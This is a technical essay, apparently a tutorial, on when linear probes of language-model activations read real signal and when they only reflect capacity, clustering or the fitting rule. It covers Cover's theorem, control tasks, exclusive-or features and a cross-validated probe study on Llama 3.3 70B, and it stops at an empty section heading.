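Above 2d, the coefficients are still growing where the sum stops, so the last few dominate it. Each of these is smaller than the next by a factor of about d/(N − d), which makes them nearly a geometric series. Removing the largest term of such a series multiplies the total by the same factor, so the probability is approximately

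d/(N − d) = 1/(N/d − 1).

This is one half at N = 3d and one tenth at N = 11d, or 12,288 and 45,056 examples when d = 4,096.

Cover noted that new examples are often ambiguous even when the training set is so large that random labels are almost never separable. He presented the result as a correction to the common belief that a large training set mostly settles how a linear classifier labels a new example. With 12,288 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a random labeling is separable with a probability below 10^−300, yet half of the separable labelings leave a new activation ambiguous.

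Above N = d, the formula gives an average over labelings, and a real labeling may leave more or less open than the average. Below N = d, every labeling leaves the label of a new example x open. With 300 training activations in 4,096 dimensions, we can choose a vector v that is perpendicular to all of them but not to x. Adding a multiple of v to the weights changes no training score but can give x any score. Similarly, if 200 held-out activations and the 300 training activations are linearly independent, some hyperplanes that fit all the training labels classify every held-out example correctly, and others classify every one incorrectly.

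Häberle and Bölcskei extended the result to data that fill only part of the space. If the training activations and the new one come from a set that spans s dimensions, s replaces d in the formula. For 300 templated statements that span ten dimensions, the probability of ambiguity is only about 3%. But if the new activation lies partly outside the span of the training data, as a piece of free text might, it is ambiguous however many templated statements the researcher collects.

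### How a probe chooses

A probe can do well despite this ambiguity for two reasons that Cover's report set aside. Activations of the same class tend to be near each other, which Cover called "bunching according to category". Training algorithms also tend to place the separating hyperplane midway between the classes rather than pick one at random.

The fitting rule matters in the earlier example with two activations, (1, 0, 1) labeled +1 and (0, 1, 1) labeled −1. The shortest exact solution is w = (1, −1, 0). It gives a new activation (2, 0, 1) a score of 2, which places it in the positive class with the training example it resembles. The weights (−2, −4, 3) also fit both labels exactly, but they are almost four times as long and give the new activation a score of −1. The training labels therefore don't determine the new activation's class, but choosing the shortest exact solution does.

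The preference for short weights helps only if the classes really differ. On random labels, accuracy on new activations is still 50%.

### Two Gaussian classes

A simple model shows how the difference between the classes, the number of examples and the number of dimensions combine. Each activation is x = yμ + z, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and z is independent standard normal noise in every coordinate. The positive class therefore has mean μ and the negative class has mean −μ. The probe has no bias term.

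We fit the probe by the difference of class means, which up to a constant factor is the average of the yᵢxᵢ. This gives

w = μ + e,

where e is the average of N noise vectors. Each coordinate of e has variance 1/N, so the squared length of e is about d/N.

For a new example, the score times the label is w·μ + y(w·z). The first term is close to |μ|², because e is nearly perpendicular to μ. The second is noise with standard deviation |w|, which is about √(|μ|² + d/N). The probe is right when the total is positive, so its accuracy is about

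Φ(|μ|²/√(|μ|² + d/N)).

If we knew μ, we could set w = μ and the d/N term would disappear. The accuracy would then be Φ(|μ|), the best any classifier can achieve in this model. The table gives values for d = 4,096.

| Length of μ | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with N = 300 | Accuracy with N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% | 74% |
| 2 | 98% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% | 99.7% |

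With 300 examples, training accuracy would be at least 99.99% in every row, including the first.

The d/N term comes from the error in estimating thousands of coordinates. With 300 examples, each coordinate of the mean is accurate to about 0.06, but together the 4,096 errors form a vector of length 3.7, longer than μ in any row of the table. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) calls this noise accumulation and reports a result by Fan and Fan that a rule of this kind does no better than guessing unless the signal is strong relative to √(d/N). This is consistent with our formula, which gives an accuracy of about Φ(|μ|²√(N/d)) when d/N is much larger than |μ|². In that case, halving the distance between the class means multiplies the number of examples needed for the same accuracy by 16.

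### What held-out accuracy adds

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, a probe's prediction for a new example is right with probability one half. This holds for any d, any N and any fitting rule, as long as the held-out examples are independent of the training examples and played no part in tuning. The number of correct predictions then has the same distribution as the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses. A probe would get 70 or more of 100 held-out examples right about once in 25,000 tries.

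High held-out accuracy therefore can't be explained by capacity alone. Extra dimensions make it easier for a probe to fit random training labels, but not to predict random test labels. If a probe with 4,096 weights is trained on 300 examples and scores 83% on a reasonably large independent test set, that accuracy reflects a real relationship between activations and labels, even though the probe's perfect training score is not evidence of one.

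Low held-out accuracy from a probe trained on a few hundred examples is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the property is absent or only that the signal is too weak to find with so little data. In the second row of the table, a classifier that used the true μ would be right 84% of the time, but a probe trained on 300 examples gets only 60%. A researcher with 100 test examples could easily take that for chance, since 100 fair coin tosses give 60 or more heads about 3% of the time. With 4,096 training examples the same probe would reach 76%, and with ten times as many, 83%.

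### The same examples under different rules

For the two-Gaussian model, no fitting rule does better than the difference of means. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, proved that averaging the examples of each class is Bayes optimal when the classes are equally common. They also noted that this gives the same classifications as least squares with an infinitely strong ridge penalty. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) reports that averaging beats ridge regression and exact fits when the classes are balanced.

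The gap can be small or very large, depending on N. For |μ| = 2 and d = 4,096, the approximate accuracies on new examples are as follows.

| Training examples | Difference of means | Shortest exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83% | 82% |
| 1,300 | 93% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 61% |

With 300 examples, the two rules give nearly the same direction, because activations in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. As N approaches d, an exact fit becomes harmful. There are almost as many equations as unknowns, which leaves little room to keep the weight vector short, and fitting the noise in every training example requires large weights in directions unrelated to the label. Adding more data at this point makes the probe worse. A ridge penalty prevents this by allowing the training scores to miss their targets.

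The strongest possible penalty isn't always best, though. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites earlier work showing that, for Gaussian classes of equal size, the best ridge penalty is infinite at any ratio of examples to dimensions. It finds that the best penalty is finite when the classes differ in size.

Uneven variance changes the ranking much more. In the activations of the previous section, ten directions held 99% of the variance. If we separate the classes by a vector μ of length 0.3 in the remaining directions, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, a classifier using the right direction would reach 99.9% accuracy. With 300 examples, the difference of means reaches about 50%, because its weight vector contains random errors along the ten strong directions. These errors add noise to the scores with a standard deviation of about 74,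 while the signal is 0.09. The shortest exact solution reaches more than 90% because it gives the strong directions very small weights.

Real activations seem to lie between these extremes. Gao and colleagues compared several rules on six models and six data sets, choosing the layer by validation accuracy. Their ridge-penalized logistic probe, with λ tuned for each layer, averaged 86.6% on test data. The same kind of probe with λ fixed at one over the number of training examples averaged 3.1 points less, and the difference of class means 4.0 points less. Averaged over all layers instead, the difference of means was 7.2 points behind. (The logistic probes used standardized coordinates and the difference of means did not, so the rule may not account for the whole gap.)

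A low score can therefore also be due to the fitting rule. For hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only the penalty, from fixed to tuned, raised the score from 69.8% to 77.0% on the same activations and labels.

### A theory of ridge logistic regression

Gao and colleagues also analyze their probe mathematically, using the model of Candès and Sur described earlier, where γ measures how strongly the labels depend on the direction β. They let N and d grow with N/d fixed, and adapt an earlier theorem on ridge logistic regression to find what the probe's weights converge to.

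In this limit, accuracy depends on the weights w only through a, the component of w along β, and s, the length of the part perpendicular to β. Three equations determine a, s and an auxiliary quantity from N/d, λ and γ.

Let Z be a new activation's position along β, and W its position along the perpendicular part of w. Both are standard normal and they are independent of each other. In suitable units, the probe's score is aZ + sW, which is positive with probability Φ(aZ/s). The label is positive with probability p(Z) = 1/(1 + e^(−γZ)). The probe is right if both are positive or both are negative, so its accuracy is the average over Z of

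p(Z)Φ(aZ/s) + (1 − p(Z))(1 − Φ(aZ/s)).

Accuracy here depends only on the ratio a/s, so the penalty affects accuracy by changing that ratio. A weak penalty lets the probe use the perpendicular directions to fit examples that received their less likely label, which increases s. A stronger penalty shrinks a and s by different proportions, and accuracy can rise and then fall as λ increases.

According to the theory, accuracy depends on N only through N/d for a given signal and penalty. To test this on real activations, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the training data, with five random seeds, in 12 settings (two models, three data sets and two layers). In each setting, they compared the measured held-out accuracy with a prediction from the formula above. They calculated the prediction using a separate classifier's estimate of each example's true score and the amount of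 noise in the probe's scores relative to that estimate.

The two agreed well. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of the accuracies, had a median of 0.86 and ranged from 0.60 to 1 across settings. The median ordinary correlation was 0.90.

This test cannot distinguish an effect of N/d from an effect of N alone, because the dimension d was constant within each setting. Accuracy usually rises with more training data, so any prediction that also rises with N would rank the six fractions fairly well. The paper also reports results for each setting at the ridge strength that gave the highest Spearman correlation, which raises the median. A sharper test would change d and N in proportion and check whether accuracy stays the same.

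The paper's accuracy results show why such a test would be difficult if it compared models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has twice as many dimensions as the 8B version, so N/d is half as large with the same data, yet average accuracy at the best layer rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The theory allows for this, since the larger model may represent the properties more strongly, but N/d alone does not predict which of two models will give the better probe.

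### Keeping fewer dimensions

Since d/N measures the cost of estimating many coordinates, a researcher can try to reduce it by discarding some of them. In the two-Gaussian model, if she keeps m directions and they contain a part of μ with length k, the accuracy becomes

Φ(k²/√(k² + m/N)).

With |μ| = 2, N = 300 and all 4,096 directions, the accuracy was 83%. If the researcher keeps only 100 directions that contain 80% of the squared length of μ, accuracy rises to 96%. But if she picks the 100 directions at random, they contain only about 2% of the squared length, and accuracy falls to 56%. Compression helps when she can identify, without using labels, directions that contain much of μ.

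Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out when this is likely. In their model, the learner finds the m directions of greatest variance in unlabeled data, then fits a linear regression to a separate labeled set using only those directions. The data have one direction with extra variance, and the target, a continuous number, may or may not depend on it.

They found three regimes when the target does lie along that direction. If labeled and unlabeled data are both scarce, the learner should keep nearly all the dimensions, because the estimated directions are unreliable. With plenty of unlabeled data and few labels, strong compression is best. With many labels, the learner can estimate all the weights well, so it has little reason to compress. The error also peaks when m equals the number of labeled examples, for the same reason that the shortest exact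 solution did badly near N = d. Choosing a smaller m avoids the peak without a ridge penalty.

They then trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews, using Pythia, a family of small language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. With 2,000 labeled examples, probes on later checkpoints benefited from stronger compression, as the theory predicts if the pretraining text serves as the unlabeled data. With much larger labeled sets, keeping more dimensions always helped. When they corrupted some of the training labels, the best number of dimensions went down. They found qualitatively similar behavior on nine language tasks and at two model sizes.

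The smallest training sets, with about 100 examples, were an exception. The best probes there again used many dimensions, whereas a simple reading of the theory suggests compressing even more. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between sentiment and the directions of greatest variance. That would fit the random-directions example above, in which compression discards most of the signal. So a researcher with only 100 labels can't assume that reducing the activations to a few main directions will help, even though the d/N term is largest with so few labels.

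### Accurate probes with inaccurate directions

Researchers often use the probe's direction as well as its predictions. Some add it to a model's activations to change the model's behavior, a technique called *steering*, and others interpret it as the direction along which the model represents the property. High accuracy, even on independent data, does not guarantee that the direction is right for either use.

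In the two-Gaussian model, the cosine similarity between w and the true direction μ is about

|μ|/√(|μ|² + d/N).

The probe's accuracy is Φ(|μ| cos θ), where θ is the angle between the probe's direction and μ. With 300 examples in 4,096 dimensions, cos θ is 0.26 for |μ| = 1, 0.48 for |μ| = 2 and 0.63 for |μ| = 3. When |μ| = 3, the probe is right 97% of the time, but its direction is 51 degrees from μ and noise makes up 60% of its squared length.

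The probe can be so accurate because the errors in w are spread over thousands of directions. A new activation has its own independent noise in those directions, so the products of error and noise vary in sign and largely cancel. The contributions along μ all have the same sign, so if the classes are far enough apart, the sum still has the correct sign. To get a cosine of 0.95 for |μ| = 3, the researcher would need about 4,200 examples, 14 times as many as for 97% accuracy.

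How much a probe's accuracy constrains its direction depends on the shape of the data. In the model that Gao and colleagues analyze, the activations form one cloud with many points close to the boundary, so a small rotation of the hyperplane misclassifies some of them. If w is at an angle θ to β, the accuracy is at most 1 − θ/180°, so an accuracy of 97% requires an angle of at most 5.4°. A reader can't tell from the 97% score alone whether the activations have this shape.

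Uneven variance can hide a large error in a probe's direction, even when the activations form a single cloud. Suppose the label depends only on the position along one direction, in which the activations have a standard deviation of 20, and the probe gives equal weight to a second direction, in which their standard deviation is 0.1. The probe's direction is then off by 45 degrees, but the extra term hardly changes any score, and the probe misclassifies only about 0.2% of activations.

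Njaradi and colleagues derive separate formulas for estimation error and generalization error. Their estimation error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights, so it counts mistakes in every direction equally. Their generalization error is the squared error of predictions on new data, so it counts mistakes more heavily in directions where the data vary more. The representation size that gives the best predictions may therefore differ from the one that gives the best weights.

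Different rules can still give different directions with unlimited data, when there is no estimation error. Let μ be (1, 1) in two dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The difference of means points along (1, 1) and classifies 74% of new examples correctly. Logistic regression gives the noisier coordinate one ninth of the weight of the other and classifies 85% correctly. The two directions are 39 degrees apart because logistic regression accounts for the noise to best separate the classes, while the difference of means ignores it.

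## When held-out examples repeat the training clusters

A probe trained on random labels scores 50% on held-out examples only if those examples are independent of the training set. Many data sets break this condition. Suppose a researcher writes 30 templates, fills in each one twelve ways, and holds out a random sixth of the 360 statements. Nearly every held-out statement then shares its template with about ten training statements. If she tosses one coin per template to label all twelve of its statements, the labels are unrelated to the statements' content. A probe can still score close to 100% on the held-out statements by learning which template got which label.

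### Clusters as effective points

Suppose the activations fall into K tight clusters and all members of a cluster share a label. A hyperplane that separates the K centers with enough margin also classifies the clusters' members correctly, including held-out ones. Cover's count therefore applies to the K clusters instead of the N examples. If K is at most d + 1 and the centers are in general position, a probe with a bias can produce all 2^K labelings of the clusters. For d = 4,096, this holds for up to 4,097 clusters, however many examples each one contains.

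If the weights w give every center a score of exactly +1 or −1, a new member displaced by z from its center gets that center's score plus w·z. The probe classifies it correctly whenever |w·z| is below 1, which is certain if the cluster is tight enough that the member lies within 1/|w| of the center. Correct classification is also very likely at much greater distances if z points in a random direction, because only the component of z along w, one of d directions, affects the score.

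For the difference of class means, we can calculate the accuracy. Let the centers be random and isotropic, let ρ be the typical cosine similarity between two members of the same cluster, and give each cluster a random label. With many training examples per cluster, the accuracy on new members is about

Φ(√(ρd/K)).

This is the earlier formula for training accuracy on random labels, with K in place of N and a reduction for loose clusters. The table gives the accuracy for d = 4,096 and ten training examples per cluster.

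| Clusters K | New members, ρ = 0.5 | New members, ρ = 0.9 | Members of new clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 300 | 99.4% | 99.98% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 97% | 50% |
| 4,096 | 75% | 83% | 50% |

An ordinary significance test does not detect the problem because it treats 100 held-out statements as independent. Shuffling the labels of individual examples doesn't detect it either. Examples in the same cluster then no longer share a label, so test accuracy with the shuffled labels stays at chance, as *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found.

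### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated the effect with words as the clusters. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving each distinct word one of these tags at random and using that tag for every occurrence of the word in the training and test sentences. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. The highest possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in training.

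They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for a linear probe and for a small neural network with one hidden layer. The first row is a baseline with trained word vectors but untrained layers for combining words with their context.

| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Network: real | Network: control | Network: selectivity |
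|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

A linear probe on layer 1 predicted meaningless tags correctly for 71% of held-out words, and the network did so for 93%. The linear probe could not store a tag for every word, since ELMo's activations have 1,024 coordinates and the corpus has tens of thousands of distinct words. But a few common words make up much of any text, so a probe can score well by storing only their tags.

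On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the network did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, a popular way to restrain such networks by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, raising selectivity for parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

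Control tasks can also change how we compare layers. By accuracy alone, layer 1 looks slightly better than layer 2 at representing parts of speech. But individual words are also easier to recognize from layer 1, and most words have a usual part of speech, so its probe may be relying on the words. The selectivity result fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. Hewitt's companion essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

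### Objections and replies

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to using control tasks. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favors those that memorize badly, and they saw no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

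They also argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available. If probing measures the information that an activation R carries about a tag T, then any probe q gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

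But by the same argument, every representation is equally good. A network that maps different sentences to different activations loses no information, so its activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, even if the network is untrained. Pimentel and colleagues themselves proved this equality for BERT, under the mild assumption that no two of its activations are identical, and concluded that the field needs a precise notion of how easy information is to extract. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* had already limited its claim to features "accessible to a specific family of functions", such as linear ones.

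The memorization objection is strong against using selectivity to choose a probe, but weaker against using the control task to interpret one. Someone who only wants correct tags has no reason to care how the probe gets them, but someone who wants to infer that the model represents grammar has to know whether the probe could have gotten them just by recognizing words.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed an alternative that measures almost the same thing. They compared how much information about a word's part of speech is in BERT's activation and in a fixed vector for the word, which ignores context. In English, the fixed vector reduced uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduced it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits over the fixed vector. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. So knowing which cluster an activation belongs to is nearly enough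 to predict the part of speech.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested another assumption, that the control score depends only on the probe. They ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. Resetting the parameters lowered control accuracy from 49% to 36% for a linear probe and from 70% to 46% for a multilayer probe. The score therefore depends on the activations too, as expected if a probe has to distinguish clusters before it can fit their labels. In the ELMo experiment, untrained layers instead raised control accuracy, probably because the trained word vectors beneath them remained easy to distinguish.

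Linear probes still tend to be more selective than nonlinear probes on recent models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found this for word identity and inflection, although the two were about equally selective on some models.

### A control task for chains of thought

The clusters need not be words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step, and recorded an activation at every token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen across 25 tasks.

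Two kinds of cluster could have inflated these scores. Activations from the same chain resemble each other, so the researchers kept all activations from a question on the same side of every split. But activations at the same position in different chains may also be alike, and the same positions appear on both sides. Because earlier positions recover the answer more often, a probe could do well just by detecting position.

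They used two controls to measure this. One gave each position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done for words. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between each activation and its outcome.

| Mean AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
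| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.55 | 0.53 |

On average, probes predicted arbitrary labels well above chance, even on questions they had never seen, but far less well than they predicted real labels. The one exception was Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the probe trained on real labels reached only 0.52, slightly below the random-label control.

The controls cover position counted from the start of the chain. An activation at position 100 may come just before the answer in a short chain and halfway through a long one, and a probe could still use such differences.

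### Two features and their exclusive-or

Clusters also arise when two yes-or-no features vary together. Write each feature as a or b, equal to +1 or −1, so that there are four conditions. If each feature shifts the activation by a fixed amount regardless of the other, the four centers are

m + au + bv,

where m is their average and u and v are the directions of the two features. These centers form a parallelogram, so by the four-point count a probe with a bias can produce 14 of the 16 labelings. It cannot produce the exclusive-or, which separates the conditions where a and b agree from those where they differ. At best it gets three of the four conditions right, or 75% if they are equally common.

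Now suppose the features interact, so that the centers are

m + au + bv + ab t.

If t points even slightly out of the plane of u and v, the four centers form a tetrahedron and all 16 labelings are separable. A probe can then read the exclusive-or using the component of t outside the plane. Its accuracy depends on the length of that component relative to the spread of the activations around their centers.

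In early 2024, an interpretability researcher tried to show that language models do not represent such combinations without a reason, but found the opposite. The test used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model with d = 5,120, and 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The researcher trained probes on a random 80% of the activations at each statement's final period and tested them on the rest.

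Probes for the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" were right almost every time on the test set, although the model has no obvious use for this combination. Probes could also decode exclusive-ors involving the truth of the statement, and the exclusive-or of two arbitrary words placed after random text. When the researcher subtracted the average representation of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the statements without "not", a probe could no longer detect "not" but could still read the exclusive-or. The formula predicts this, since the subtraction removes bv and leaves ab t.

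The researcher tested whether any network of this size would produce this result by chance, since a few centers in thousands of dimensions are almost never exactly coplanar. To do this, they shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays, which kept their values but destroyed what the model had learned. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", but on the exclusive-or they did no better than 75%, the most a linear probe can score when the centers form a parallelogram. This is evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result.

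The shuffled-weights control doesn't rule out every accidental cause. Any nonlinear layer gives t some length, so the control shows only that t was too short to read in the shuffled network. In another researcher's small simulation, random networks made exclusive-ors readable when the input repeated each feature many times, but not when it contained each feature once. Shuffling the weights may have removed this kind of redundancy. A third researcher got no higher than 75% in a preliminary attempt with a different model and the sentiment of product reviews.

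Probes for truth on the shuffled network scored well below 50% on the test set. The full set contained every statement with its negation, so a country's name did not predict truth across it. If statements about India were mostly true in the training part, they had to be mostly false in the test part, and a probe that had learned to associate India with truth did worse than guessing. The scores well below chance disappeared in a different test with 10,000 examples.

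### What the extra direction does to a probe

If a model encodes exclusive-ors, a probe trained under one condition may fail under another. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on examples where b is always −1. The difference of class means is then proportional to u − t. When b is +1, the classes differ along u + t instead. The probe's signal in the new condition is therefore proportional to

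(u − t)·(u + t) = |u|² − |t|².

If u and t are equally long, accuracy falls to 50%. If u is longer, the probe still tends to work, and if t is longer, it tends to reverse the classes. In LLaMA-2-13B, the basic features were much more prominent than their exclusive-or. "Not" lay along the direction of greatest variance and "Alice" along the direction of third-greatest variance, while the exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

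*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives one account of how training could produce the extra direction as a by-product. Newgas trained a one-layer network to compute the *and* of every pair among 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time. In the trained network, each neuron had a weight on every input, and each weight took one of two values, one positive and one negative. Any pair of inputs therefore divides the neurons into four types, each with a different pattern of response. A suitable weighted sum of the four gives the *and*. Other weighted sums give any other function of the two inputs, including the exclusive-or, which the network's task didn't require. If the exclusive-or's direction is shorter than a basic feature's, as in LLaMA-2-13B, reading it takes larger weights, so a ridge penalty should push a probe toward the basic feature.

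Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, measured transfer between conditions directly. They gave Llama and Qwen models a game in which each made-up word has a correct response, left or right, and all the correct responses reverse from time to time without warning. They probed for the *context*, which is whichever of the two sets of correct responses currently applies. They tested the probes with *cross-condition generalization*, in which the test set contains only conditions absent from training.

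When the models correctly applied a reversal to words they had not yet seen under the new rules, probes decoded the context with 86% accuracy on familiar word pairs and 85% on new pairs. The cosine similarity between the context directions for different words was only about 0.5. If u and t are perpendicular in our formula, t would be a little over half as long as u, which is short enough for the probe to transfer.

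Other comparisons showed a larger gap. Zeng and Wang also grouped the activations into eight conditions by context, response and reward. In models fine-tuned on the game, ordinary decoding of context reached 87%, but accuracy on new conditions was 67%. In the lower layers of the original models, accuracy on new conditions was 29%, well below chance, as we would expect if interactions between the features outweighed the direction for context.

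### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode an animal's task from the activity of its neurons. They measure *shattering dimensionality*, the share of all two-way splits of the experimental conditions that a linear decoder can read. It is an empirical counterpart of Cover's fraction, with each condition as a point and its repeated trials as a cluster.

Three yes-or-no variables give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* averages decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions. With two variables there are only three even divisions, one for each variable and one for their exclusive-or.

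If the eight centers form an exact cube, a hyperplane can produce only 7 of the 35 divisions. Three of these split the centers by a single variable, and the other four group a corner with its three neighbors. For each of the remaining 28, the best hyperplane still classifies six or seven of the eight conditions correctly. The mean accuracy could therefore be as high as 89% without any interaction between the variables, although ordinary fitting rules often do worse on the inseparable divisions. Reporting the divisions separately, especially the exclusive-ors, is more informative than reporting only the mean.

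Definitions also differ. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* averages the accuracy of telling two conditions apart over all six pairs of four conditions. This version doesn't test exclusive-ors. Any two distinct points are separable, so four conditions at the corners of a parallelogram could score 100%.

High dimensionality can be useful to the brain. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reviews a monkey study in which neurons responding to nonlinear mixtures of task variables raised the dimensionality of population activity, allowing a simple readout to support many more classifications. But this flexibility makes a single probe's result harder to interpret. If a decoder can read nearly every division of the conditions from held-out trials, its success on one of them is no evidence that that division has a special role in the brain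 or the model.

### Holding out whole clusters

The remedy is to put each cluster entirely in either the training set or the test set. In the opening example, the researcher would train on 24 templates and test on the other six. The coin tosses for those six templates are independent of everything the probe has seen, so its expected accuracy on random labels returns to 50%.

For combinations of features, she can hold out conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder that learns to distinguish circles from triangles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. The test also distinguishes a basic feature from an exclusive-or. If she trains a probe for the exclusive-or at one value of a and tests it at the other, the signal is proportional to |t|² − |v|². The probe transfers only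 if t, the direction for the exclusive-or, is longer than v, the direction for b. A random split can give a perfect score even when t is short.

Splitting by cluster reduces the effective sample size. If the six held-out templates are tight clusters, the probe gives every statement from a template the same answer, so the 72 held-out statements provide only six independent results. A probe with no information would have a 50% chance of being right on each template and would score 100% about once in 64 tries. The researcher therefore needs many clusters, or has to repeat the split until every cluster has been in the test set, and should calculate uncertainty from the number of clusters.

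Clustering also makes training less effective. In the two-Gaussian model, training on 3,000 independent examples gave 99.7% accuracy for |μ| = 3 and d = 4,096. If the 3,000 examples instead come from 30 very tight clusters, members of each cluster have nearly the same noise, and accuracy on new clusters falls to about 77%. A low score on held-out clusters may therefore mean that the training set had too few clusters.

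The researcher also has to decide which clusters to hold out. Holding out only templates or only country names leaves the other shared between the training and test sets. Mehrafarin and Konstas used a broader split, testing their Llama probes on entirely different tasks, and the mean AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66. The mean was 0.71 when the training and test tasks required the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they did not, so at least part of what the probes had learned was specific to the kind of problem.

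## How to check that a probe reads signal

*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a probe with 100 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, which is far fewer examples per dimension than the other published probes we compared. As the paper notes, a probe of this size can fit any labels, so evidence that it reads signal has to come from other checks.

### A probe trained on 100 prompts

The 100 prompts were everyday requests, such as comforting a friend whose father had just died. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 58 and asked for clarification on the other 42. The researcher wanted to know whether the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted which it would do. They recorded this activation at every fourth layer, 20 layers in all, and trained a ridge-penalized logistic probe at each.

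*Five-fold cross-validation* divides the prompts into five groups of 20 and trains five probes, each on four of the groups. Each probe then classifies the group it wasn't trained on, so every prompt gets one held-out prediction, and capacity alone can't produce a high score.

The study also used *nested* cross-validation, choosing the ridge penalty by a second cross-validation within each set of 80 training prompts, so the test prompts did not affect the choice.

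The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a probe that always predicts the larger class scores 0.5 rather than 0.58. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866.

Finally, the researcher shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onward, the score with the real labels was higher than all 200 scores with shuffled labels. The p-value at each of these layers is (1 + 0)/(1 + 200), or about 0.005, because the formula counts the real labeling as one of the possible shuffles.

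The result at layer 0 shows why comparing a probe with its shuffled runs is better than using a textbook formula. If the 100 predictions were independent coin tosses, balanced accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the layer 0 score of 0.63 would be 2.6 standard deviations above chance. Yet the paper lists only layers 4 and later as beating their shuffled runs. The shuffled scores at layer 0 must therefore vary more than coin tosses would, probably because any two of the five probes share 60 of their 80 training prompts.

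Together, these checks make it very hard to attribute the 0.866 to capacity, tuning or luck, but they don't show which difference between the two groups of prompts the probe detects.

### What a smaller model can predict

A vague request is more likely than a clear one to get a clarifying question from any model. A probe could therefore predict Llama's behavior by detecting vagueness, even if the activation contained nothing about what Llama was going to do.

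To measure this, the researcher trained the same kind of probe on activations from Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72, so more than half of the larger model's advantage over chance is available from a model that was only given the prompts.

The remaining 14 points are harder to interpret. They amount to about 15 prompts in 100, and they come from comparing the best of 20 layers in the large model with the deepest layer tested in the small one. The larger model may also just represent the prompts in more detail, as the paper acknowledges. A closer comparison would use a model of similar size that responds differently to these prompts.

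### Adding and removing the direction

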